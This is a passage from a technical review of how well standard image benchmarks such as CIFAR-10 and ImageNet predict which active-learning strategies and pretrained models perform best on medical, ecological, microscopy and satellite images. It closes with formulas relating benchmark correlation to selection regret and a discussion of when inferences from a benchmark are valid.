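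- FlexMatch reached 74.5% on AIROGS with the CIFAR-10 settings and the larger training set, three points above the baseline.

So a method that uses a threshold can still do well on unbalanced data. The choice of metric also matters, because balanced accuracy gives the rare glaucoma cases half the total weight, and ordinary accuracy would penalise a bias towards "healthy" much less.

### Choosing which images to label

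Active learning works in rounds. In each round, a network trained on the images labelled so far scores the unlabelled ones, an expert labels a batch chosen using those scores, and the network is retrained. The rule for choosing the batch is called the query strategy.

| Strategy | Which images it picks |
|---|---|
| Entropy | those with the most uncertain predictions, by −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ |
| Margin | those whose two likeliest classes have the closest probabilities |
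| BALD, BatchBALD | those on which repeated predictions disagree when random parts of the network are switched off |
| Core-set | those least like any labelled image, judged by the network's features |
| BADGE | a varied set that would change the network most |

Ueno, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of Query Strategies*, compared six strategies for choosing which images to label against a baseline of random choice, using CIFAR-10 and five real-world datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, started with a random tenth of the training images and added another tenth each round.

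On CIFAR-10, Entropy, Core-set and BADGE needed 35,000 labels to match the accuracy of training on all 50,000, or 30% fewer. Two strategies based on clustering needed 20% fewer, and BatchBALD did no better than random choice. The researchers report the same pattern on EuroSAT. Entropy, Core-set and BADGE were also the strategies that beat random choice on retinal scans and brain MRI.

Results on CIFAR-10 predicted the right group of strategies for these datasets, but not for the two industrial ones. On photographs of road surfaces, where some labels are wrong, additional labels didn't improve the score under any strategy. On photographs of manufactured parts, BatchBALD did best with 700 labels and Entropy did badly. Few of the parts are defective, and BatchBALD happened to pick many defective ones early, while Entropy picked mostly flawless ones.

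Ueno and colleagues then let a network trained on the full dataset choose which images to label, to see how much a better-informed choice could help. It made no difference on CIFAR-10 or EuroSAT, but it did on other datasets, including the manufactured parts. Researchers who develop strategies on CIFAR-10 may therefore not see the benefit of improving the network that chooses the images.

They left semi-supervised methods out of their benchmark on the grounds that MixMatch and FixMatch work only on natural images. This was too pessimistic, since Huang and colleagues measured gains of 12.4 and 9.3 points on colorectal tissue.

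### The first few hundred labels

A tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images, more than many medical projects can afford to label. In *Making Your First Choice*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested much smaller labelling budgets on three medical datasets and on CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest. Scores are areas under the ROC curve, in percent. A dash means the strategy missed at least one class entirely.

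| Strategy | Colorectal tissue, 899 labels | CT scans of organs, 345 labels | Blood cells, 119 labels | CIFAR-10-LT, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.6 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 62.0 |
| Consistency | 97.6 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 67.1 |
| Core-set | 97.5 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 65.9 |
| Margin | 96.0 | 85.9 | – | 81.9 |
| BALD | 95.3 | – | 93.5 | 64.9 |
| Entropy | 87.5 | – | – | 65.6 |

All five strategies for choosing which images to label beat random choice on CIFAR-10-LT, but only one of their 11 scores on medical images did. Margin scored 20 points above random choice on CIFAR-10-LT and seven points below it on the CT scans. The contrast may partly reflect the share of images labelled, which was ten times larger for CIFAR-10-LT. Results on CIFAR-10-LT also varied between runs by 15 to 17 points for every strategy except Margin, so only Margin's advantage there is clear.

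Missed classes explain much of the failure. With 26 colorectal images, random choice covered 95% of the nine classes on average, while Entropy covered three. When Chen and colleagues used the true labels to force an equal number of images per class, Margin's score with 499 colorectal images rose from 91.0 to 97.9, above random choice. A real project can't balance classes this way because it doesn't have the labels in advance.

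Their own strategy gets a similar effect by clustering the features of a self-supervised network and picking typical images from each cluster. With 0.1% of the images labelled, it beat random choice by about two, three and five points on the medical datasets. Its gain on CIFAR-10-LT was 21 points with 20% labelled, so the CIFAR result correctly predicted an improvement but greatly overestimated its size.

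Wang and colleagues varied the budget on the same medical images. The table gives accuracy for colorectal tissue and the area under the ROC curve for skin lesions, both in percent.

| Strategy | Tissue, 300 labels | Tissue, 6,000 labels | Skin, 300 labels | Skin, 6,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.9 | 89.1 | 61.4 | 77.2 |
| Margin | 76.6 | 86.9 | 56.5 | 79.5 |
| BADGE | 75.7 | 87.2 | 61.7 | 79.2 |
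| Entropy | 68.9 | 89.1 | 55.4 | 78.8 |
| Core-set | 64.7 | 88.6 | 63.1 | 75.8 |

Entropy and Core-set, two of the three winners on CIFAR-10, were 7 and 11 points worse than random choice on tissue with 300 labels. With 6,000 labels, no strategy beat random choice on tissue, but most did on skin. The skin scores with 300 labels vary by two to nine points between runs, so the ranking of strategies there is very uncertain.

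### Pretrained features and a study from 2026

The ranking of active-learning methods on CIFAR itself changes with the label budget and the network. In *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on frozen DINOv2 features and added 100 CIFAR-100 labels per round. After 16 rounds, accuracy was 90.9% with Margin and 90.7% with BADGE, compared with 89.2% with random choice. Entropy (88.6%) and Core-set (88.0%) did worse than random choice, although they had been among the best methods on CIFAR-10 with thousands of labels per round.

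This low-budget CIFAR ranking resembles the one for colorectal tissue. Seven strategies, counting random choice, appear both here and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Spearman's ρ between the strategies' CIFAR-100 scores after 4, 8 and 16 rounds and their tissue scores with 300 labels is 0.61, 0.71 and 0.90, respectively. For skin lesions, the corresponding values are 0.66, 0.43 and 0.03, based on six strategies because Margin and least-confidence selection are identical there. Six or seven strategies are too few for firm conclusions, but matching the label budget looks at least as important as matching the type of image.

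Gupte and colleagues found that the choice of first batch matters most in the early rounds. Picking one CIFAR-100 image near the centre of each of 100 clusters gave 72.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for 100 random images. By round 16, the difference had nearly vanished for every strategy. Variety within each batch also helped. When they clustered the most uncertain images and took one from each cluster, the Entropy strategy's second-round accuracy rose from about 58% to 75%.

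DropQuery, a new strategy that combines these lessons, had the best record on eight sets of natural images. Four of those sets were used to guide its design, which probably inflated that record. On images of blood cells, retinas, skin lesions and cultured cells, it was a strong competitor but not the clear winner.

*ActiveAugment* (2026) is more encouraging about transfer, although it uses active learning to pick augmentations for images that already have labels. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi tested eight query strategies on four natural and four medical datasets under one protocol, with 1,000 images from each. BADGE, Margin, Entropy and Core-set did better than three other strategies on both handwritten digits and fetal ultrasound.

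Using the same protocol everywhere removes the differences in budget and tuning that complicate the other comparisons, so this is some evidence that changing the images alone doesn't change the ranking of the strategies. The evidence about accuracy on ordinary images is limited, because much of the advantage appeared on artificially altered test images, and each unaltered test set had just 100 images, on which an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three points.

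## Recent pretrained models on scientific, medical and satellite images

A team with a few hundred labelled images rarely needs to train a network from scratch, because it can download one pretrained on a large part of the web. In Fang's 2023 study, the largest CLIP network beat all 19 networks in the main comparison on all six real-world datasets, which suggested that broad pretraining might make the choice of model matter less. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer models on many more kinds of image. In these studies, general web-trained models are hard to beat on ordinary colour images, but ImageNet accuracy remains a rough guide to which of them will do best. The only web benchmark these studies use to compare models, if they use one at all, is ImageNet, so they provide only indirect evidence about CIFAR-10.

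### Nine ecology tasks with frozen features

Stevens tested 46 pretrained checkpoints (released sets of network weights) from 11 model families on BioBench, a collection of nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images from drones, microscopes, camera traps, museum specimens and other sources. All results use frozen features. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in BioBench scores (95% interval: 20% to 58%).

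| Checkpoints | ρ with ImageNet | 95% interval for ρ | Published share of pairs misordered | Share for normal scores | Share across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.64 | 22% | 31% | 27% to 35% |
| Above 75% on ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 30% | 36% | 27% to 45% |

The published shares are too low because they were calculated by putting ρ into a formula meant for τ. The corrected shares are approximate because they assume normally distributed scores. They imply that ImageNet accuracy orders about two-thirds of pairs correctly, and possibly not many more than half among the stronger checkpoints.

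The paper is also inconsistent about how far ρ falls. In the results, ρ is 0.55 for all checkpoints and 0.42 for those above 75%, but in another passage it drops from 0.82 to 0.55 at the same threshold. The first pair is probably the intended one because it is reported with confidence intervals. The values below 0.25 in the introduction are for three individual tasks, and the tasks listed in the text differ from those in the figure.

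Stevens concludes that ImageNet accuracy stops predicting performance on these tasks once models pass 75%, but range restriction alone could produce the fall in correlation from 0.55 to 0.42. By the formula given earlier, this would happen if the spread of ImageNet accuracy among the stronger checkpoints were 70% of the full spread. The real reduction was probably much larger. Stevens lists the best checkpoint from each of the 11 families, and ImageNet accuracy has a standard deviation of 21 points across all 11 but only 3 points across the six above 75%. A reduction that large would lower a correlation of 0.55 to about 0.10. The formula is only approximate for ranks, and the other 35 checkpoints may be spread differently, but there is no evidence here that the relation itself changes at 75%.

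ImageNet accuracy also correlates much more strongly with average BioBench score among the 11 listed checkpoints (ρ = 0.92) than across the full set. The five general-purpose models (SigLIP 2, SigLIP, DINOv2, AIMv2 and CLIP) rank in the same order on both benchmarks, apart from a tie on ImageNet. Much of the disagreement in the full set must therefore involve the unlisted checkpoints, which are presumably smaller or older versions of the same models.

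Averages hide large differences between tasks. BioCLIP 2, a model specialised in biology, has much lower ImageNet accuracy than SigLIP 2 but is far better at identifying fungi and plants.

| Task | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 88.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Fungus species | 39.0 | 34.2 | 51.0 |
| Plant species, dried specimens | 65.2 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| Plant species, photographs | 47.9 | 51.5 | 53.8 |
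| Traits of fish | 70.7 | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| Animals in camera traps | 29.3 | 30.5 | 24.7 |
| Animal behaviour, drone video | 58.4 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| Mammal behaviour, web video | 73.9 | 57.1 | 46.4 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 43.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

SigLIP 2 has the best average of the 11 models, but it comes first on only one of the nine tasks, mammal behaviour, which is also the only one with web-scraped images. Someone who chose it for its ImageNet accuracy would lose 12 points on fungi and 8 on dried plants, but only about one on camera traps.

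The two tasks missing from the table are too hard for these models' scores to be very informative. On plankton, the 11 models scored between 2.1% and 4.2%, and guessing gives 2.1%. On recognising individual beluga whales, none scored above 9.2%, although a method built for the task has reached 66.5%. Stevens nevertheless plots the whale task as one of three examples to show ImageNet losing its predictive value.

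### Microscope images and untrained networks

On some microscopy benchmarks, pretrained networks score about the same as networks with random weights. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, compared the frozen features of pretrained and untrained networks on images of cell cultures and tissue. They also tried simple statistics such as the average brightness of each channel. For reference, they ran the same networks on ImageNet, where the untrained ones did badly.

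RxRx3-core, a cell-culture benchmark, uses a network's outputs to build a profile for each of 736 genes. The score is the share of gene pairs with a known functional link that appear among the 5% most similar pairs of profiles. Untrained vision transformers did about as well as pretrained ones and as OpenPhenom, a model pretrained on cell images. A single layer of random filters was also competitive. Pretrained and untrained transformers ranked the gene pairs similarly, so they seem to rely on much the same simple cues.

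Deeper layers of pretrained networks gave better results on ImageNet, as one would expect if they contain more abstract features, but on RxRx3-core performance stayed level or fell with depth. A weak correlation between ImageNet accuracy and RxRx3-core scores would therefore tell us little about which network had learned more useful features. Higher scores on RxRx3-core are possible, since two private models pretrained on large collections of similar cell images had about 1.5 times the recall of the other networks.

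Pretraining mattered more on other microscopy data. In JUMP-CP, where the task is to match images of cells treated with the same compound, pretrained networks consistently beat untrained ones, though the gap varied widely between compounds. In HEST-1k, the task is to predict gene activity from images of tumour tissue. The next table gives the correlation between predicted and measured activity for the best model of each kind.

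| Model | Kidney | Prostate | Skin | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Pretrained on other kinds of image | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Pretrained on tissue images | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Number of cells only | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Pretraining on tissue images gave the best result for all four tumours. But counting the cells worked as well as any network pretrained on other images for the colon tumours, and nearly as well for the prostate tumours. Svatko and colleagues don't report how well ImageNet accuracy predicts the ranking of the pretrained networks on these tasks. Their results do show why a benchmark needs simple baselines before anyone draws strong conclusions from its rankings.

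### Fine-tuned networks on medical images

Models can rank differently on medical images than on ImageNet even after fine-tuning, which might narrow the difference by repairing features that suit the medical images badly. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained networks on breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with between 780 and 109,309 images per dataset. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, did better than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT, on all four datasets, although BEiT is more accurate than ResNet on ImageNet.

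The accuracy gaps may be small, since the paper's introduction describes the convolutional networks' predictive power only as competitive. The study's main subject is calibration, which measures whether a network is right as often as its confidence implies. If a network is 80% confident about a group of images, it should be right about 80% of them. The researchers sorted the predictions into 15 groups by confidence and calculated

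expected calibration error = Σ (nⱼ/n) × |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|

where nⱼ is the number of images in group j and n is the total. A value of zero is best. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). On the medical datasets, ConvNeXt was better on both counts.

The best method for correcting a network's confidence after training also differed between ImageNet and the medical images. Methods that fit a flexible curve to the confidences worked best on ImageNet, but temperature scaling, a simpler method that adjusts a single number, was the most reliable on the medical images.

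Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have an advantage because medical diagnosis often depends on local texture. This is hard to establish with two networks of each kind, especially as their pretraining also differed. ResNet was pretrained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, while the other three were also pretrained on a larger version.

Specialised medical pretraining doesn't reliably beat general pretraining either. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compares compact ImageNet-pretrained networks with larger specialised ones on retinal images. On a three-class task with 2,264 eye photographs, eight pretrained models averaged 98.1% validation accuracy, while four networks trained from scratch averaged 87.4%. Pretrained models with 27 to 29 million parameters were nearly perfect, and those with 300 million did no better. The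 correlation between size and accuracy was not significant (p = 0.24), but this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the study tested few models and accuracy on the task was already close to 100%.

*From pre-training to downstream performance*, a 2026 study of several kinds of medical scan, found that specialised pretraining beat pretraining on large general datasets only when the pretraining images closely matched the target images. It also found that performance varied considerably between collection sites, so the model that performs best on one hospital's scans may not perform best on another's.

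### Satellite models under one protocol

Published scores for satellite models are difficult to compare. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers and found 252 cases where at least two papers gave a score for what looked like the same experiment. The scores mostly agreed closely, but they differed by at least five points in 47 cases, and by at least ten in 18 of those. Differences that large can reverse a ranking, so the most useful evidence comes from studies whose researchers ran every model themselves.

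Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 models on 19 datasets in *GEO-Bench-2*. Each model got up to 16 tuning trials per dataset, then five repeated runs with the best settings. They left out EuroSAT because most well-trained models exceed 98% on it. The table gives the ranks of nine of the models. Multispectral tasks need bands beyond the visible ones, and multi-temporal tasks use several images of the same place.

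| Model | Pretraining images | Colour and near-infrared | Multispectral | Multi-temporal | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-L | satellite | 1 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | ImageNet | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-Large | web | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Clay | satellite and aerial | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| TerraMind Large | satellite | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
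| Prithvi 2.0, 600M | satellite | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 (DeCUR) | satellite | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The broad ranking of general models carries over to this benchmark. Both ConvNeXts pretrained on ImageNet beat the much older ResNet-50 in all nine groups of tasks, and the larger ConvNeXt beat the smaller in seven. ResNet-50 ranked in the bottom two in nearly every group, whether or not it was pretrained on satellite images.

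Which strong model is best depends on the task. General models did well on high-resolution colour images, while models that can use the additional bands took the top three places on multispectral tasks. Across all 14 models, the colour and multispectral rankings correlate at ρ = 0.55 and order 27 of the 91 pairs differently. The two rankings differ about as much as the BioBench and ImageNet rankings do, so no general benchmark could have predicted both perfectly.

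### A hundred models on satellite images

A larger comparison, *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), trained linear classifiers on frozen features from 98 pretrained models and two simple baselines, using six datasets. When all models received only the three colour channels, DOFA, a satellite model, had the best average rank (3.8), followed by the web-trained DINOv3 ViT-L (4.4). Four of the top ten were ordinary ImageNet models.

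They don't report ImageNet accuracies, but their list includes seven of the nine architectures that ranked in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot. The next table uses the highest-ranked version of each.

| Architecture | Order on ImageNet | Average rank on satellite images, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 1 | 88.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 2 | 16.7 |
| Vision Transformer | 3 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 54.8 |
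| DenseNet-161 | 5 | 34.6 |
| MobileNetV3 | 6 | 46.0 |
| VGG-19 | 7 | 77.3 |

Spearman's ρ between the two orders is 0.11. Without EfficientNetV2 it is 0.77, so this one model family accounts for most of the disagreement. Larger versions of EfficientNetV2 did even worse, with average ranks of 91.8 and 94.2. The cause may be how these models were trained rather than the satellite images, since training choices such as label smoothing harmed frozen features far more than fine-tuned networks in Kornblith's experiments. The published tables have no fine-tuned results for EfficientNetV2 that could test this explanation. The comparison is also inexact because the satellite study used existing pretrained weights, while the ImageNot study trained its networks from scratch.

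Adding the other spectral bands changed the order a great deal. OlmoEarth v1.3, a satellite model, had an average rank of 51.7 on colour images. With all bands, on four of the datasets, its average rank was 3.8, the best of 85 models. DINOv3 ViT-L fell to an average rank of 33.2 on the same test. Of the 53 models pretrained on natural images, 49 lost accuracy when the researchers adapted their first layer to accept more bands, an effect that a ranking based on ordinary photographs can't measure.

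Pretraining on satellite images instead of web images makes little difference to accuracy on colour satellite images. *DINOv3* (2025) compares two frozen seven-billion-parameter networks, one trained on web images and one on satellite images. The web-trained network averaged 81.6% on six satellite classification tasks, and the satellite-trained network averaged 81.1%.

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested several measures for choosing between frozen models using only unlabelled images. The most reliable was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a network's outputs vary. Across 260 models, its correlation with accuracy (ρ) was −0.60 on CIFAR-100 and −0.63 on ImageNet, but only −0.21 on EuroSAT's satellite images and −0.18 on Places-365, a collection of web photographs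 of scenes. A measure that works on CIFAR-100 can therefore fail on satellite images, but since the correlation is also weak on Places-365, the difference between web and satellite images doesn't explain this failure.

### What changes when the network can adapt

Lehmann and colleagues also compared ways of adapting models for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. They tried freezing the network and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the predicted and true areas overlap.

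When fine-tuned with LoRA, DINOv3 ViT-L had the best average rank of 34 models over 14 datasets. Besides the satellite version of DINOv3, only two specialised satellite models were in the top ten. But the gaps between models on individual datasets were again large. On multispectral flood images, OlmoEarth v1.2 scored 88.8, while DINOv3, which used only the colour channels, scored 76.3. On aerial land-cover photographs, DINOv3 scored 52.7 and OlmoEarth scored 43.4.

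Ten models were tested with frozen features, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Kendall's τ with the frozen ranking was 0.82 for LoRA, so 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order, and 0.69 for full fine-tuning, so 7 did. Simumba and colleagues found a larger effect, with more than 20% of pairs changing order between frozen and fine-tuned models. The ranking can also depend on the classifier used with the frozen features. In the comparison of 100 models, replacing the linear classifier with one that uses the labels of the five most similar training images gave a τ of 0.60, so about 20% of pairs changed order.

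Some of these changes are noise. On any one classification dataset, the 95% intervals of two models from the top ten overlapped 73% of the time, and the five best models' average scores were within 1.2 points of one another. Part of the mismatch between ImageNet and BioBench may also come from freezing the networks, so a team that plans to fine-tune can't assume that the BioBench order will hold for its models.

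## Choosing a method when the benchmark is a weak guide

A hospital or mapping agency choosing a method wants to know how much accuracy the choice will gain or lose. Under some simplifying assumptions, a short formula can convert a correlation coefficient into this gain or loss. By this formula, even a mediocre benchmark is worth consulting, but a few hundred labelled images from the target dataset are often more useful.

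### What a correlation is worth in accuracy

Suppose a team has k candidate methods whose true accuracies on the target dataset have a standard deviation of σ, and it picks the one with the best benchmark score. If the benchmark and target scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, the expected advantage over a method picked at random is

expected gain = r × σ × E[max of k]

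E[max of k] is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. On average, the winner's benchmark score is that many standard deviations above the benchmark mean, and its target score is r times that many standard deviations above the target mean.

Selection regret is the target accuracy lost by choosing the method that scores best on the benchmark instead of the one that is best on the target. If benchmark and target accuracy are jointly normal across methods, the expected regret is (1 − r) × σ × E[max of k], where r is the correlation between the two accuracies, σ is the standard deviation of target accuracy across methods, and E[max of k] is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws, one for each method compared.

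With ten methods and σ = 2 points, picking the best method would gain 3.1 points on average over picking at random. Picking the method with the highest benchmark score would gain 1.7 points if r were 0.56, leaving a regret of 1.4. That is the correlation between CIFAR and both skin lesions and satellite images for small-data training methods. If r were 0.1, which is close to the value for cassava leaves among Fang's stronger networks, the gain would be 0.3 points and the regret 2.8.

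These are averages, and even at r = 0.56, the method that scores highest on the benchmark is worse than the average candidate about one time in six. The confidence interval for that r is about 0 to 0.86, which corresponds to a gain of 0 to 2.6 points.

Both r and σ have to describe the methods the team is still considering. If ruling out the weak ones has halved the spread of benchmark scores, the expected gain is halved too.

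In *Which Model to Transfer?*, Renggli, Susano Pinto and colleagues (2020) argue that regret is a better measure of a selection rule than correlation. Regret is the accuracy lost by not picking the best available model, which they express as a share of the chosen model's errors. Picking a model with 80% accuracy when one with 85% was available is therefore a relative regret of 25%. They fine-tuned 46 pretrained models on 19 tasks, which included medical and satellite images. Four of their five model pools included specialists pretrained on narrower subjects such as plants. In the two pools limited to networks no larger than a ResNet-50, choosing by ImageNet accuracy left a relative regret above 25% on about 30% of the tasks.

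### A validation set from the target

The team could instead train all ten methods on the target dataset and compare them on labelled images that it has held out. With 500 such images and accuracies near 80%, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, or a variance of 3.2. The true accuracies have a variance of 4, so the validation scores correlate with them at

√(4 / (4 + 3.2)) = 0.75

This beats 0.56, and it raises the expected gain from 1.7 to 2.3 points.

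| How the team chooses among ten methods | Methods trained on the target | Expected gain | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Benchmark with r = 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Benchmark with r = 0.56 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 validation images | 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 500 validation images | 10 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Top three on the benchmark (r = 0.56), then 500 validation images | 3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
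| Perfect knowledge | – | 3.1 | 0 |

For n validation images, the correlation in this example is √(n/(n + 400)), which reaches 0.56 at about 180 images. A benchmark with r = 0.56 is therefore about as informative as 180 labelled target images, and one with r = 0.1 is about as informative as four. If a team with 500 validation images also used the r = 0.56 benchmark and weighted the two sources properly, the correlation would rise from 0.75 to 0.79 and the expected gain would rise by 0.15 points.

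The calculation assumes that each method is tested on its own 500 images, so that the errors in the ten validation scores are independent. In practice the team would use the same images for all ten methods, which makes the comparison more reliable. Suppose exactly one of two methods is right on 16% of the images. The standard error of the difference in their scores is then √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for separate sets of images. If this holds for every pair, the correlation rises to 0.85 and the break-even point falls to about 90 images.

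Closely matched methods are much harder to separate. If σ is 0.5 points instead of 2, validation on 500 separate images correlates with true performance at only 0.27, and it would take about 2,900 images to match a benchmark with r = 0.56. The benchmark would probably predict less well too, because r tends to fall when candidates are similar. But the choice also matters less, since even perfect knowledge would gain only 0.8 points.

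Rare classes cause a similar problem. If a sample of 500 skin images had the same share of melanomas as the competition data, only about 44 would be melanomas. A detection rate of 80% measured on those 44 images would have a standard error of six percentage points.

The validation images also have to resemble those the method will be used on, so a hospital shouldn't rely on scans from another hospital with a different scanner. The winning method's validation score will be too high on average, because the team picks the highest score, which is partly due to luck. In the example with 500 images, the excess averages about 1.8 points. The team therefore needs a separate test set to report the final accuracy.

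The larger practical objection is that validation requires training every candidate on the target data and holding out images that can't be used for training during the comparison. A team with 500 labeled images in total may not be able to spare many.

### Discarding methods and picking among them

The benchmark can reduce this cost by removing unpromising methods before any training. Under the same assumptions, if two methods' benchmark scores are δ standard deviations apart, the chance that the higher-scoring one is also better on the target is

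Φ(rδ / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.56, this is 55% for methods a quarter of a standard deviation apart, 68% for methods one standard deviation apart, and 92% for methods three apart. So the same benchmark that barely beats a coin toss between two leading methods can fairly safely rule out a very poor one. With r = 0.1 it can do neither, because even a gap of three standard deviations gives only 58%.

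In the table, training only the three methods that score highest on the benchmark and choosing among them with 500 validation images gains about 2.2 points, almost as much as training all ten. With r = 0.1, the same shortlist would gain only about 1.5 points, so a team with a poor benchmark should train more candidates or choose the shortlist another way.

Renggli and colleagues tested a shortlist of two models, the one with the best ImageNet accuracy and the one whose frozen features gave the best results with a linear classifier on the target images. Training a linear classifier takes far less compute than fine-tuning. Neither rule was reliable alone. Choosing by linear classifier usually identified the right specialist for flowers and pets, but it did worse than choosing by ImageNet accuracy on EuroSAT and performed poorly when all the candidates had been pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning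 one model from each rule worked better overall than fine-tuning the linear classifier's top two.

Renggli and colleagues report slightly optimistic figures because they count whichever of the two models had the higher test accuracy. A user with 200 validation images, as in their tasks, would sometimes pick the less accurate one.

Choosing the validation images carefully can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method for teams that already have several trained models and many unlabelled images. CODA first uses the class that the models jointly favour for each image as a provisional label, and estimates from these labels how often each model confuses one class with another. From these estimates it calculates the probability that each model is the best. An expert then labels the image expected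 to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and CODA updates its estimates and repeats the process.

In over half of 26 selection tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and in over 80% it needed fewer than 100. Using randomly chosen validation images would usually take many more labels, although the comparison with the example above is loose, since being within one point is easy if many candidates are nearly as good as the best. Kay and colleagues designed the method for accuracy, so a clinic that needs kappa or the area under the ROC curve can't use it as it stands, and it doesn't reduce the amount of training required.

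### How a field can overfit its datasets

Dataset-level overfitting can happen without anyone tuning on test images. Suppose each new idea improves accuracy by an amount g on images in general, plus an amount s that applies only to images like those in the benchmark. Researchers try many ideas and publish the ones with a large total, g + s. If g and s are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the part of a published gain G that holds in general is on average

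G × var(g) / (var(g) + var(s))

If the variances are equal, half of every published gain is specific to the benchmark. Other researchers then build on the published ideas, so the benchmark-specific gains accumulate even if everyone uses a proper validation split. Like other dataset-level overfitting, this wouldn't show up in tests on new images of the same kind.

ImageNet's labels may be an example. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) compared models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on corrected ones. Among the less accurate half of the models, the two rose together almost in a straight line, but the relation weakened among later models. Several models matched the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. Beyond that point, a model can gain accuracy on the original benchmark by learning the labellers' habits, which also affect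 the labels of the training images.

A weaker relation near the top could also come from the narrow range of scores there. Label errors may have little effect on the ranking, since scores on the original and corrected labels had a correlation of 0.99 across the 12 self-supervised methods that Ozbulak compared.

Liao and colleagues distinguish three patterns: progress on one dataset may carry over fully to another, carry over at first and then level off, or not carry over at all. They also separate the trend across all methods from how a single method performs. ResNets, for example, beat the older VGG design on the web datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but VGG-16 beat every ResNet in Fang's camera-trap experiments. A team deciding whether to replace its current method needs evidence about that specific replacement, and a correlation across nineteen networks is only indirect evidence.

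### When an inference from a benchmark is valid

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, much like psychological tests. A score alone supports very little. Drawing a stronger conclusion requires stating it, listing the conditions under which it follows, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the conclusion where the evidence is weak. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions for five kinds of inference.

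| Inference | What it concludes from a score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | performance on new data of the same kind | test data independent of the models; independent draws from one distribution; enough of them |
| Extrapolation | performance on other relevant benchmarks | results robust across related problems and data; scores informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualization | performance on the task in general, such as image classification | the benchmark captures the essential parts of the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success |
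| Predictability | the best performance anyone could achieve | varied enough models and enough data; all relevant features measured |
| Decision | what somebody should do | the decision rule reflects usefulness, is fair across subgroups and has no harmful wider effects |

They describe these conditions as sufficient, so weaker ones may be enough in some cases. They also borrow a comparison from Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who likens each step in an argument to a span of a bridge. If one step fails, the whole argument can fail.

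For a clinic that picks a method by its CIFAR-10 score, the first step in the reasoning is sound. The second is the weak one, because results on medical images vary so much between studies. The clinic can skip the third, a claim about image classification in general, because it only needs good performance on its own images. The last step needs its own evidence, because a method can have the best accuracy on skin images and still miss more cancers than another, or work worse for some groups of patients.

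Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same analysis to ImageNet. They conclude that its error rates are a poor guide to error rates elsewhere, but that its model rankings have been quite stable, and they consider this stability enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. Some tests support the claim about rankings. On one of the new ImageNet test sets of Recht and colleagues, none of the 13 models with the highest top-5 accuracy on the original test set moved by more than one place.

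This is a good reason to think that research on ImageNet produced more than better ImageNet scores. It is much less useful to a clinic choosing among this year's best models for retinal photographs, because the evidence Freiesleben and Zezulka cite for stable rankings comes from web images, and much of it compares models that differ widely in quality.

### How many datasets a suite needs

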